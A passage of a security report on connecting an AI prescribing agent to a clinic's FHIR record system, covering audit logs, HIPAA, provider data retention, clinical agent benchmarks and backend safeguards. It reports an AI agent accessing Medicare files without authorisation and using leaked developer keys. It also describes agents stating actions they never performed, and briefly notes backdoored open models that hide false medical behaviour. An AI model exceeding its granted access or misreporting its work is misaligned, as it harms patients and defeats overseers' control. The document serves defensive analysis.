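- The agent service can prove its identity with a private key when it requests a token. HL7 prefers this to a shared password because the secret never travels over the network.
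- The backend can limit how many charts each token opens. If the limit were 30 an hour, a clinician token that lasted an hour would expose at most 30 charts rather than 2,000. A doctor working through a long list of overdue blood tests might reach the limit too.

### An agent in Medicare's files

An agent may also reach data that nobody meant it to have, even when no attacker is directing it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, according to Infobae's *Una IA de Anthropic descubre fallas en un sistema de salud* (2026). Australian authorities said that it accessed public and non-public files without authorisation, but they had no sign that it had looked at medical histories or patients' personal information. The government has opened an investigation, so that assessment may change.

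The incident involved a statistics portal rather than a record system, so it is poor evidence that an agent could break into a hospital's charts. The delay should worry a clinic more. OpenAI detected the access in August, and Services Australia, which runs Medicare, received notice on 10 September in an email to a general mailbox. A clinic that relied on a supplier to report such an incident could likewise wait three months to find out, so it needs alerts from its own backend.

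Infobae also reports that OpenAI's agents used developer keys available online to query the US Census Bureau. The data was public and the harm appears slight. But any agent that found a key to the clinic's backend in published code could use it in the same way.

### Access that leaves no audit entry

An alert works only if the backend records the access, and Epic has found that its software did not always do so. In September 2026, Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, told a conference that the company had tested its code with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. According to TechTarget's *Health-ISAC*, Anthropic had given an early version to selected companies and open-source developers in April because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The New York Times reported the results of Epic's test on 30 September.

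Epic used Mythos to find out how attackers might reach confidential records with open-source AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Epic’s AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*. Stirling Martin, Epic's chief security officer, said that certain configurations of MyChart, the company's patient portal, could let outsiders view charts without leaving an entry in the audit log.

The test did not establish whether an intruder could also change records. Christopher Rowland, who wrote the Times report, considers that possibility especially worrying. *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System* (Hook, 2026) describes his hypothetical example of hackers secretly removing penicillin allergies from thousands of charts. Nobody has reported anything like it.

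Faulkner said Epic had paused hundreds of projects to work on security and would continue for about six more weeks. But a day later, Epic said its development schedule had not changed since it presented the schedule to customers in August. Both statements could be true if Epic had already planned the pause by then.

Neither Faulkner nor Epic has said that anyone exploited the flaws, but a flaw that leaves no audit entry could also hide the evidence of its use. Epic has not disclosed the exact nature of the flaws, according to SC Media's *Epic pauses product development amid cybersecurity concerns*, so outsiders cannot judge how easy they were to exploit.

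The lisinopril agent uses the FHIR interface rather than MyChart, and Epic's findings do not show that the interface has the same fault. But the clinic gave the agent-to-backend boundary an invisibility score of 2 because it assumed that staff would find a theft if they checked the logs. If a theft could go unlogged, the invisibility score would rise to 3 and the product of the boundary's scores would rise from 36 to 54, equal to that of the record-to-prompt boundary.

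The clinic can look for missing entries by comparing logs. Every chart that the agent reads should leave an entry in both the agent service's log and the backend's. If only the backend has one, somebody else may be using the agent's token. The clinic can also record requests at the network gateway, the computer through which they reach the backend. A request that appears there but not in the backend's log would point to a fault like Epic's. Somebody has to run these comparisons regularly, which is a burden for a small clinic.

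### What an audit entry must record

A complete log can still be too vague to show who or what placed an order. Suppose it records that a doctor created a prescription for 20 mg of lisinopril at 10:42. The entry would be the same whether she typed the order herself, approved one the agent proposed, or had her access token stolen and used by someone else.

FHIR has two resources that can be used to distinguish these cases. An AuditEvent describes something that happened, such as a search or a write, and usually comes from the server that handled it. A Provenance resource describes where a piece of data came from and usually comes from the application that created the data. Both use the term "agent" for every participant, whether a person or a program.

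| Question | Where the answer belongs |
|---|---|
| Who had signed in? | An AuditEvent participant that refers to the doctor |
| Which program sent the request? | Another AuditEvent participant that refers to the agent software and its version |
| Which record did it read or change? | The AuditEvent's link to that version of the record |
| Who approved the change? | A Provenance participant with the role of verifier |
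| What did the approver see? | The Provenance resource's link to a saved copy of the card |

A simplified Provenance resource for the new prescription might look like this:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Provenance",
  "target": [{ "reference": "MedicationRequest/790" }],
  "recorded": "2026-10-07T10:42:09Z",
  "agent": [
    {
      "type": { "text": "author" },
      "who": { "reference": "Device/record-agent" },
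      "onBehalfOf": { "reference": "Practitioner/56" }
    },
    {
      "type": { "text": "verifier" },
      "who": { "reference": "Practitioner/56" }
    }
  ],
  "entity": [{
    "role": "source",
    "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/card-4411" }
  }]
}
```

The first participant is the software that wrote the prescription on the doctor's behalf, and the second is the doctor, who approved it. If a nurse had made the request and the doctor had approved it, "onBehalfOf" would refer to the nurse. The last element links to the saved card, so an investigator can check whether the card said 20 mg. A Provenance resource with one participant and no link to the card would still be valid FHIR.

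The agent service supplies this information, so an attacker who controls the service could invent an approval. The backend's AuditEvent is better evidence because the backend produces it independently. Provenance can also include a digital signature, which would make a false approval much harder to create if the doctor's signing key stayed outside the agent service.

The clinic has to protect the log from the agent too. A token with `system/*.cruds` covers every resource type, including AuditEvent and Provenance where the server offers them. A thief with that token could delete the evidence of the theft unless the server has a separate rule against it. The log should also identify tokens by a reference number and never contain the tokens themselves, so that someone who steals the log doesn't get working credentials.

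Even a detailed log entry may contain a false reason for access. In January 2026, Epic and four healthcare organisations sued Health Gorilla, a network that exchanges health records, and several other companies (Epic, 2026). They allege that companies obtained nearly 300,000 records through the network by falsely claiming to treat the patients, and that the defendants inserted junk data into charts to make the treatment look genuine. The alleged requests would look like ordinary care in a log.

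A log may also record only the name of an organisation. Epic accused SelfRx, a company that manages chronic conditions, of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain. Epic dropped those claims in June, and SelfRx says it does not know who took the records (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*).

Working out what an intruder took can also be slow. According to Sharp HealthCare's *Notice of Oracle Health/Cerner security incident*, somebody gained access to the systems of Oracle Health, a record vendor, as early as 22 January 2025 and obtained patient data. One affected hospital, Tri-City Medical Center, did not have a verified list of its patients until 12 February 2026, more than a year later.

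### What American law requires

In the United States, the clinic must follow the HIPAA Security Rule, the federal regulation on protecting electronic health information. Three of its technical requirements apply directly to the boundary between the agent and the backend.

| Requirement | What the clinic must do | What it means for the lisinopril agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Allow in only the people and programs with access rights, and give each user a unique identifier | The agent needs rights of its own, and its requests should be traceable to a particular doctor |
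| Audit controls | Record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data | The log has to cover reads as well as writes, and somebody has to look at it |
| Integrity | Protect patient data from improper alteration or destruction | The backend should reject a write from a program without the right to make it |

A service token shared by all staff fits poorly with the first requirement, because the backend cannot tell one user from another. Even if the agent service keeps its own list of users, a thief with the token would not appear in it. The rule also requires the clinic to review its logs regularly, but it does not mention FHIR or scopes, or specify what each log entry must contain. A clinic could therefore satisfy its wording and still be unable to tell an approved prescription from a forged one.

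Some of the rule's measures, including encryption of stored data and automatic logoff, are "addressable", which means a clinic may use an alternative or leave the measure out if it documents why that is reasonable. Automatic logoff matters here because a colleague could otherwise approve a card in the doctor's unlocked browser.

The Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter version of the rule in January 2025, which would make nearly all of these measures compulsory. It would also require an inventory of the technology that handles patient data, presumably including the agent, and multi-factor authentication, in which a user needs something besides a password to sign in. Multi-factor authentication would make it harder to sign in as the doctor but would do little against the theft of a token, because the thief uses a session the doctor has already opened.

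In 2025 the department gave May 2026 as its target for a final rule. Under the proposal, the rule would take effect after 60 days, and organisations would then have another 180 days to comply. Even if the final rule appeared on schedule, it would not bind the clinic until about the end of 2026, so the clinic must meet the existing rule if it connects the agent now.

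## Patient data held by the model provider and other suppliers

HIPAA also applies to business associates, the companies that handle patient data on a clinic's behalf. The model provider becomes one when the agent first sends it part of a chart. In the lisinopril task, this happens seconds after the doctor's request and before she sees an approval card.

### What each prompt contains

The design of the agent service determines how much patient data the provider receives. When the task concerns a lisinopril dose, a careful design fetches only the data relevant to that dose, rather than fetching the whole chart and relying on the model to find the relevant parts.

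| Part of the prompt | Whole chart | Minimal |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | System prompt, tool definitions, doctor's request | The same |
| Identity | Name, date of birth, address, phone number, record number | Age and sex |
| Results | Everything on file, including an old HIV test | Latest potassium, creatinine and blood pressure, with dates |
| Medicines | Every prescription, past and present | Current medicines and doses |
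| Allergies | The full list, with comments | Coded reactions to drugs |
| Notes, letters and portal messages | All of them, including psychiatric notes and details about relatives | None |

The minimal prompt includes the other medicines because some of them, such as potassium supplements, also raise potassium.

Each resource contains more than the model needs, so fetching fewer of them is not enough. An Observation with a potassium value usually also identifies the patient, and may include a comment from the laboratory. The agent service can pass the model only the value, unit and date. The model also doesn't need the patient's name to draft her message. It can write a placeholder, and the agent service can insert the name when the draft comes back.

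Each prompt the agent sends to the model includes the results of its earlier tool calls, so the provider receives the same patient data repeatedly. An average task in Liu and colleagues' benchmark takes 27 tool calls, which means 28 prompts if the calls are made one at a time. A psychiatric note returned by the first search appears in 27 of those prompts, and a provider that logs every prompt stores 27 copies of it.

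The approval card cannot prevent any of this. Rejecting both cards stops the prescription and the message from reaching the backend, but by then the provider has already received everything the agent read. The clinic could add a card before the first search, but it would appear with every task and doctors would soon click through it without reading. Limiting what the agent service may fetch protects the data without requiring doctors' attention.

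Sending this data to the provider is lawful with the right contract. The clinic then depends on the provider to delete it on time, but the provider does not always control when it is deleted.

### A court order that stopped deletion

The agent service reaches the model through the provider's API. OpenAI normally keeps API prompts and answers in its logs for up to 30 days. In 2025 a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and other news organisations interrupted the routine deletion of these logs.

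On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data". The New York Times wanted OpenAI to save possible evidence that its model was unlawfully using the newspaper's material, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI slams New York Times for demanding ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025) that the order overrode its users' privacy choices without evidence to justify it.

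OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains which customers the order affected:

| Covered | Exempt |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| The API under an ordinary contract | The API with zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store prompts or answers |

The court clarified the Enterprise exemption only at a hearing on 27 May, two weeks after the order. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI continued to hold some data dating from April to September because the Times still demanded it, but no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

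In November OpenAI was fighting another order, which required it to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The order did not affect API customers or ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu and Business versions, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

Suppose the clinic had used its agent under an ordinary API contract on 2 June 2025. OpenAI would normally have deleted the prompts by 2 July, but the order required it to keep them until at least 26 September. This would have applied even though neither the clinic nor its patients were involved in the lawsuit. OpenAI would not have broken its contract, because its terms, like Anthropic's, allow longer retention when the law requires it.

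OpenAI kept the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access, so preserving it was not a leak. Still, a promise to delete data after 30 days was much weaker than an agreement not to store it, because a court could order OpenAI to keep logs it had already stored.

### Serviceaide and other suppliers

The model provider may not be the only outside company with a copy of patient data. Serviceaide, which sells AI agents, manages IT support for Catholic Health, a six-hospital system in Buffalo, New York. From 19 September to 5 November 2024, one of Serviceaide's databases was open on the internet without a login. It contained data on 483,126 Catholic Health patients, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Unsecured Serviceaide Database Exposed Data of 483,000 Catholic Health Patients*.

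In its *Notice of Security Incident* (2025), Serviceaide told patients that the data might include Social Security numbers, prescriptions, clinical information and passwords. The company had found no evidence that anyone copied the data but could not rule out that someone had. The HIPAA Journal's *Serviceaide Pays $1.8 Million to Settle Data Breach Litigation* refers to an unauthorised third party with access to the network, which goes further than Serviceaide's account.

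Serviceaide's notice covers only its own database and mentions no intrusion into Catholic Health's record system. The hospital's logins and audit logs could not protect the copy in Serviceaide's database. Neither Serviceaide nor the HIPAA Journal attributes the exposure to an AI agent, so the case is evidence of the risk from suppliers in general.

Serviceaide learned of the exposure on 15 November 2024 but did not notify patients until 9 May 2025, partly because it took until March to identify whose data was in the database. While denying wrongdoing, it later agreed to settle the resulting lawsuits for $1.8 million, or less than $4 per patient before legal fees.

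According to Providence's *Patient notice regarding vendor privacy event* (2026), intruders had access to the network of Pinnacle, a consulting firm, in November 2024. Pinnacle did not tell Providence, a hospital group, that patients might be affected until 30 December 2025, more than a year later.

A supplier can also fail to notice a theft. A breach at Perry Johnson, a company that transcribes medical dictation, exposed the data of more than 13 million people (Smalley, 2026, *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack*). The company's software recorded the hackers' movements but did not alert the security team. According to the New York attorney general's office, the company found out only when the hackers told it.

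The clinic scored the agent-to-provider boundary at 27 because an intruder would have to break into a well-defended organisation. A small company that stores the agent's logs, the sixth boundary mentioned earlier, may not be as well defended, and a single setup mistake could expose its copy of the data. With reachability at 2 and the other three factors at 3, this boundary would score 54, the same as the record-to-prompt boundary.

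### What the contracts cover

HIPAA requires a business associate agreement before a supplier handles patient data for the clinic. The agreement limits how the supplier may use the data and requires it to report breaches, which it must do within 60 days of discovering them. Under the GDPR, the European data protection law, the clinic is the controller and the provider is its processor. Their contract must restrict the provider to the clinic's documented instructions, control its use of other suppliers, and require it to delete or return the data when the service ends.

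These contracts give the clinic rights if something goes wrong, but they don't make a badly configured database safer. They may also exclude features a developer would like to use.

Anthropic's agreement covers ordinary requests to its API. On accounts set up for health data, Anthropic blocks file storage, batch processing and the tool that fetches web pages. It allows connections to outside tools, but the agreement doesn't cover data sent to third parties through them. If the clinic used another company's connector to reach its record system, it would need a separate agreement with that company. The lisinopril agent doesn't need such an agreement because the agent service connects directly to the backend.

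After signing the agreement, an API customer must also ask Anthropic to activate the service for patient data. The agreement covers only the organisation account used to accept it, so it would not cover a developer who tested the agent on real charts through another account.

OpenAI offers a similar healthcare addendum, but it does not cover live web search. It can cover searches of stored pages if the account has zero data retention.

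OpenAI does not train models on business customers' data by default, and Anthropic promises not to without explicit permission. These policies address a common worry that the provider will train future models on the charts.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Zero data retention removes most of what an intruder could steal from the provider later and what a court could order it to preserve. OpenAI requires customers to apply for it, and the name promises more than the terms provide:

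- Some features store data anyway. OpenAI's Conversations feature keeps a conversation on its servers until the customer deletes it. A developer might choose it to avoid sending the whole chart again with every prompt.
- Prompt caching saves some of the model's work on a prompt so that it can process the same text faster next time. OpenAI may hold this encrypted data for up to 24 hours.
- OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and a person reviews them. A false alarm could put a clinical photograph of a child in front of a reviewer.
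- OpenAI can make particular models ineligible for a customer after written notice, for example to investigate a severe risk.
- Anthropic's version excludes logged metrics and may not cover data shared with third parties.

Until recently, customers with zero retention also could not use Anthropic's strongest models. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept prompts to these "covered models" for 30 days, because some kinds of misuse are visible only across many requests. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff cannot read these prompts by default, but approved reviewers may when software flags possible harm.

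The choices for a clinic that has signed the agreement appear in Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*:

| API account | Does the agreement cover patient data? | Can it use the strongest models? |
|---|---|---|
| Set up for health data, standard retention | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary, zero retention | Yes | No, unless Anthropic authorises it |
| Ordinary, standard retention | No | Yes |

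The last row is an easy mistake to make, because the agent would work perfectly well while sending charts outside the agreement.

Customers in regulated industries objected to the 30-day rule. In August OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention for its frontier models and previewed automated monitoring that would not show prompts to its staff (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). In September Anthropic also allowed eligible customers to use its new Fable 5.1 model with zero retention, and a later system would store the data needed for monitoring in cloud storage that the customer controls (Willing, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, 2026).

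Anthropic changed its terms twice in three months. The clinic should check the terms whenever it changes models, and confirm which account its agent uses.

### Removing identifiers

The clinic could also try to send data that no longer identifies anyone. HIPAA allows two methods. An expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small, or the clinic can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers and dates more precise than a year. The second method works poorly for the lisinopril task, which depends on whether the potassium result is from last week or several months ago.

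If the agent service writes "three days ago" instead of the date, the provider could still work out the date from when the prompt arrived. The clinic should therefore still treat the prompt as patient data and keep its contract with the provider in place.

Free text is harder to de-identify. A program can delete a field labelled "name", but a letter might describe the patient as the head teacher who collapsed at the village fair, and her neighbours could identify her from that without a name or number. Names can also look like other words, so a program may mistake the surname "Parkinson" for a diagnosis and leave it in, or delete the diagnosis as a surname.

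Small error rates add up over a whole chart. Suppose a program finds 99% of identifiers and its errors are independent. The chance that it misses at least one of *n* identifiers is

P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is about 87% for a chart with 200 identifiers and about 5% for a prompt with five. Leaving the letters out therefore protects the patient better than removing identifiers from them, although the agent may then miss a warning that appears only in a letter.

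Removing the record number also prevents the model from putting the wrong one in a tool call, if the agent service takes the number from the doctor's session and adds it to each call itself.

### Regional and self-hosted models

A clinic may want its data to stay in its own country. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions, but guarantees that the model will also process the data in the chosen region only for the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A clinic that chose one of the other seven, which include the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, could have its prompts processed abroad. Account and usage data may leave any region.

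Location does not settle which courts have power over the data either. OpenAI's duty under the 2025 order had extended to conversations from Europe.

A self-hosted model runs on the clinic's own computers, so no prompt has to leave the clinic. Goh and colleagues note that strict privacy rules often lead health organisations to self-host, but they warn about tampering. An attacker can alter a freely available model so that it gives false medical information while its benchmark scores stay the same. Hidden behaviour of this kind can also survive the usual safety training. Before installing a model, the clinic would have to find out who had modified it.

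It would also have to secure and maintain the computers. A large hospital with its own security staff might do this well. A small clinic could easily make a mistake like Serviceaide's, so it is probably safer sending minimal prompts to a provider that doesn't store them.

### The agent service's own logs

Zero retention at the provider does little to protect patient data if the agent service keeps every prompt for years. The clinic can usually log less. The agent service can record which version of which Observation it read instead of copying, say, a potassium result. An investigator can then look up the result in the backend, provided that the backend keeps old versions. The clinic has to keep the approval cards because they are the evidence of what the doctor agreed to. The service could automatically delete full prompts after two weeks, but older faults would then be harder to explain.

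Monitoring tools need the same attention. Anthropic lets customers export activity data from Claude Code and Cowork to their own monitoring tools, but its business associate agreement does not cover the exported data, which for Cowork includes session content by default. Anthropic's health settings for these products turn off crash reports to third parties, which is a sensible default for the clinic's agent too.

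### When the model changes or disappears

The provider can also cause harm without disclosing patient data. If it changes the model but keeps the name, an agent that passed the clinic's tests might later misread doses. OpenAI lists some models with a date in the name, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and others without one, such as gpt-6-astra. A dated name makes it easier for the clinic to stay with the version it tested.

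The model provider can change the safeguards around the model. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July 2026 with new safeguards. A stricter filter might, for example, block a legitimate question about an overdose.

The clinic can watch for changes by regularly running the agent on invented patients, including one with raised potassium and one with an unusual dosing schedule. This catches large changes more reliably than small ones. If a new version made a dangerous mistake in 3% of cases, a test with 50 patients would miss it about 22% of the time (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). With 150 patients, the chance of missing it would fall to about 1%.

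The suspension of Fable 5 was also an outage that no technical precaution by the provider could have prevented. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It responded by disabling both models for every customer, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The models were unavailable for 19 days.

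Anthropic's other models continued to work, so a clinic could have switched to one of them, ideally one it had already tested. A second provider would protect against a wider outage, but another company would then receive patient data and the clinic would need another contract. The doctor should also be able to open charts and prescribe without the agent.

An outage at the provider can leave a task half finished. Suppose the doctor approves the 20 mg prescription and the provider fails before the model drafts the message. The new prescription is in the record, but nobody has told the patient about it. The agent service should show the doctor which steps are complete, so that she can write to the patient herself.

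## Wrong writes without an attacker

A provider outage can leave a patient's record wrong, and so can the model's own errors. The model may choose the wrong code, omit an order or send the right one twice, even when nobody has hidden an instruction in the chart and every supplier's system is working. Researchers have measured these errors mostly on test servers, and the results depend heavily on how each server handles the agent's writes.

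### A benchmark that never writes

MedAgentBench tests agents on 300 tasks that use the de-identified records of 100 real patients. Two internal-medicine doctors wrote the tasks, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks. In a typical task, the agent looks up a patient's latest magnesium result and orders a replacement dose if the level is low. It has up to eight rounds to search a FHIR server, send it a new resource or finish.

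Recent models score well. *Cura 1T* (2026), a developer's report on a medical model, gives success rates of 94.0% for that model and 93.7% for the strongest rival in the comparison. The model had scored 84.7% before the developer trained it on invented examples of the same kinds of write, so its final score partly reflects practice for this test. Before that training, it often identified the right clinical action but left out a required field, used a wrong code or produced a resource that didn't match the request.

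Even a perfect score on MedAgentBench would not show that the record was correct afterwards, because the benchmark does not execute the agent's writes. It checks that it can parse the request, then returns a success message. The benchmark is designed this way because the server takes about 90 seconds to start.

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) investigated how the success message can hide a failed write. They sent the same ServiceRequest, the FHIR resource for a test or referral, to two addresses on the benchmark's server. The server created the order when the request went to the address for that resource type, but returned an error and created nothing when it went to the general address. An agent that used the general address during the benchmark would still receive a success message, so it would have no reason to try again.

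### Five runs of the same task

Bellibatlu and colleagues also tested whether an agent does the same thing each time it receives the same task. They used 50 MedAgentBench tasks that can involve a write and two small models that a clinic could run on its own computers, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, both compressed to save memory. They ran each task five times with identical inputs on each model at each of two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token), for 1,000 runs in all.

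| Number of tasks in which | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one run produced an order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| The orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Some runs produced an order and others did not | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| The orders went to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| The code, value, drug or dose differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

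The last row matters most to a patient. In one task, Llama recorded a blood pressure of 118/77 in three ways. One run put the whole reading under the code for systolic pressure (the first number). Another put 118 under the code for diastolic pressure (the second number), and a third put 77 there. In a magnesium task, one run ordered a gram of the drug and another recorded an observation instead. The dose differed between runs in three tasks.

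The benchmark's score did not reflect many of these differences. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks at the higher temperature, all five runs were marked as failures, although their orders differed.

These agents are weak and passed only 18–31% of their runs. The content of an order changed only in tasks that the agent failed at least once in five runs, so the experiment shows inconsistency in how the models fail, but not in how they succeed. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that a leading model might show no such inconsistency.

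Setting the temperature to zero made the output exactly repeatable when the server handled one request at a time. But when the server processed several requests together, as it would in a busy clinic, four of twelve test settings produced more than one answer. The answers differed only in wording, not in any medical order, but a clinic still can't assume that a test at temperature zero will repeat exactly. It should run the lisinopril task several times and compare the drug, dose and patient in each proposed write.

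### From the chart to a missing order

PhysicianBench is a harder test because its server executes the agent's writes and the grader checks the resulting record. Liu and colleagues adapted its 100 tasks from real cases in which a family doctor asked a specialist for advice. An agent must pass every checkpoint to complete a task, and tasks have almost seven checkpoints on average.

GPT-5.5 did best of the 12 models, completing 46% of tasks in a single attempt, but it succeeded consistently over three attempts on only 28%. In a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32% and the best open-source model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 19%. These results date from May 2026, and newer models may do better. They are still a useful correction to the 94% on MedAgentBench, whose tasks are much shorter.

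About half of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning, and 19% concerned carrying out actions. In a close comparison of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, the most common execution failure was that the agent described an action in its written plan but never created it in the record.

One case shows how such failures build up. A 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of adrenal hormones, had written to her doctor about fatigue and unstable blood pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to review her treatment and write a plan. Her problem list gave the condition as "unspecified", but a telephone note said it was secondary, meaning the cause lay outside the adrenal glands. The model found this note and called it "very informative".

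The agent then concluded from a raised hormone level that she had the primary form, a disease of the glands. It recommended fludrocortisone, which can raise blood pressure and replaces a hormone her body was still making. Her blood pressure had already reached 164. The dose was an ordinary 0.1 mg a day, so it would not have looked unusual on an approval card.

Liu and colleagues also say that the agent mentioned an urgent cardiology referral but never created the order. However, the plan they print recommends the referral only if her blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks, so the agent may have been right not to order it yet. But the condition was in a text file, which will not trigger a reminder to check her blood pressure next month.

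The lisinopril agent could easily make a similar mistake. It might write "repeat potassium in two weeks" in its summary without proposing the blood test. The doctor would see cards for the prescription and the message, approve both and reasonably assume the test had been ordered. The cards show only actions the agent proposed, so they wouldn't reveal the missing test. The list of completed steps that helps after an outage would help here too, provided the agent service builds it from the server's replies and not from the model's summary.

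### An approved error in later summaries

A mistake that does reach the record can affect the agent's later work. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) studied this in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, using notes from 300 hospital admissions that predate language models. One model rewrote a passage in a note and added, as a possibility, a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the record. Another model then read all the notes and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. For comparison, it also read a version with the same rewritten passage but no added diagnosis.

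The main model repeated the added diagnosis in 25% of cases when it was commonly associated with the patient's illness and in 16% when it was not. Five other models repeated associated diagnoses in 6% to 31% of cases. Nearly all the summaries kept the diagnosis as a possibility. Standard measures of summary quality did not reveal the change.

A clinician on the team reviewed 24 cases and judged that only 14 of the additions were unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and five of the seven seemed likely to cause unnecessary tests or a change in care. The numbers are small, and the errors were artificial. No doctor approved the altered notes, so the rates don't show how many errors a review would miss.

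The route is still plausible in a clinic. Suppose the lisinopril patient mentions a cold during a visit, and an AI tool drafts a note that lists "possible cough from lisinopril". The doctor approves the note without noticing the error. A month later, the agent includes the cough in a summary for a colleague, who changes the drug. The colleague's card shows the new drug correctly, but nothing on it identifies the mistaken note as the source of the change.

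Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci also added AI-written summaries to the notes without inserting any errors. Later summaries were slightly worse than when the added text was copied from human notes, and the effect grew with the amount of added text. Human notes rephrased by a model had no such effect, so the cause was the content of the AI summaries rather than the fact that a model wrote them. A "written by AI" label would therefore not be enough. The agent service should link each diagnosis in a summary to the original note, so the colleague can check where the cough came from.

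### Controls at the backend

Several controls can stop a wrong write even if the doctor approves it. The first is to give the model narrower tools. Fire Arrow's *MCP for FHIR*, a white paper from a vendor of such systems, recommends a tool like `record_blood_pressure(patient_id, systolic, diastolic)` instead of one that can create any observation. The tool's code would then choose the address and the two medical codes, which would prevent most of the errors in Llama's 118/77 reading. The model could still swap the numbers, but the tool could reject a systolic pressure lower than the diastolic.

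For the lisinopril task, the clinic could give the model a `change_dose(prescription, new_dose)` tool. The tool would copy the drug and the patient from the existing prescription, so the model could not change either. But programmers would have to write and maintain a tool for every kind of action, and the doctor would have to do anything the tools don't cover herself.

Next come rules about the content of the order. FHIR does not supply them, so the clinic has to add its own, and each one catches only certain mistakes:

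| Rule before the backend accepts the order | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 80 mg of lisinopril a day | 200 mg | 40 mg instead of 20 mg |
| No more than double the current dose | 40 mg, because the current dose is 10 mg | A wrong dose between 10 mg and 20 mg |
| No increase if the latest potassium result is missing, old or above the clinic's limit | An increase based on a misleading summary | A result that the laboratory has not sent yet |
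| No drug that matches a recorded allergy | Lisinopril for a patient with a coded reaction to it | A reaction described only in a letter |

The potassium rule is especially valuable because it uses the laboratory result directly, so it would still work if a letter made the agent omit a high value from its summary. If the backend shows the doctor why it refused the order, the top-ranked failure's invisibility score falls from 3 to 1 and its product from 54 to 18. The score for the same boundary would stay high for facts that no rule covers, such as a specialist's warning in free text.

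Rules also need data that software can recognise. The example prescription near the start of the lisinopril task identifies the drug only by the text "lisinopril". An allergy check works more reliably with a standard drug code, so the backend should refuse any prescription from the agent that lacks one.

The agent can also save its prescription with the status "draft". As with a proposal, the doctor then has to sign it in the record system. This protects the patient only if every connected system treats drafts as inactive, so the clinic should test that its pharmacy link does. Drafts should expire, because a colleague might otherwise sign one weeks later, after the patient's condition has changed.

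A version check catches changes made while the doctor is reading. Suppose the card appears at 10:40, and at 10:41 a colleague sees a high potassium result and stops the patient's lisinopril. At 10:42 the doctor, who doesn't know this, approves the increase. FHIR servers can give each resource a version number that rises with every change, and a program can send an update that the server accepts only if the number hasn't changed since the program read the resource.

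A new prescription has no earlier version to check, so `change_dose` can combine it with an update to the old one in a transaction, which the server must carry out completely or not at all. A shortened example looks like this:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Bundle",
  "type": "transaction",
  "entry": [
    {
      "request": {
        "method": "PUT",
        "url": "MedicationRequest/789",
        "ifMatch": "W/\"3\""
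      },
      "resource": {
        "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
        "id": "789",
        "status": "stopped"
      }
    },
    {
      "request": { "method": "POST", "url": "MedicationRequest" },
      "resource": {
        "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
        "identifier": [{ "value": "card-4411" }],
        "status": "active"
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The first entry stops the 10 mg prescription only if it is still at version 3, and the second creates the 20 mg one. Because the colleague's change has raised the version to 4, the server rejects both. The agent service should then read the chart again and prepare a new card. If it only fetched the new version number and repeated the request, it would bypass the check.

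The transaction also prevents the chart from listing two active lisinopril prescriptions. The transaction needs permission to update prescriptions, which would be risky to include in the agent's own token. The clinic can avoid that risk by running `change_dose` as a small backend program that makes only this change. A version check on the old prescription would not detect a new potassium result, so the potassium rule has to run again when the change is written.

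### When the reply gets lost

Duplicate orders often start with a network fault. The backend stores a prescription, but its reply never arrives. The agent service times out and sends the request again, so the patient has two prescriptions. Resending would have been correct if the first request had failed before the backend stored anything, but the agent service gets the same error in both cases.

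*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from MedAgentBench to simulate 60 cases in which the server stored the write and then returned a timeout. An agent using Qwen3-8B created 51 duplicates with ordinary automatic retries and five without them. It created none with MedGuard, a program that looks for an equivalent record before and after each write and repeats the request only if it finds no record from the first attempt.

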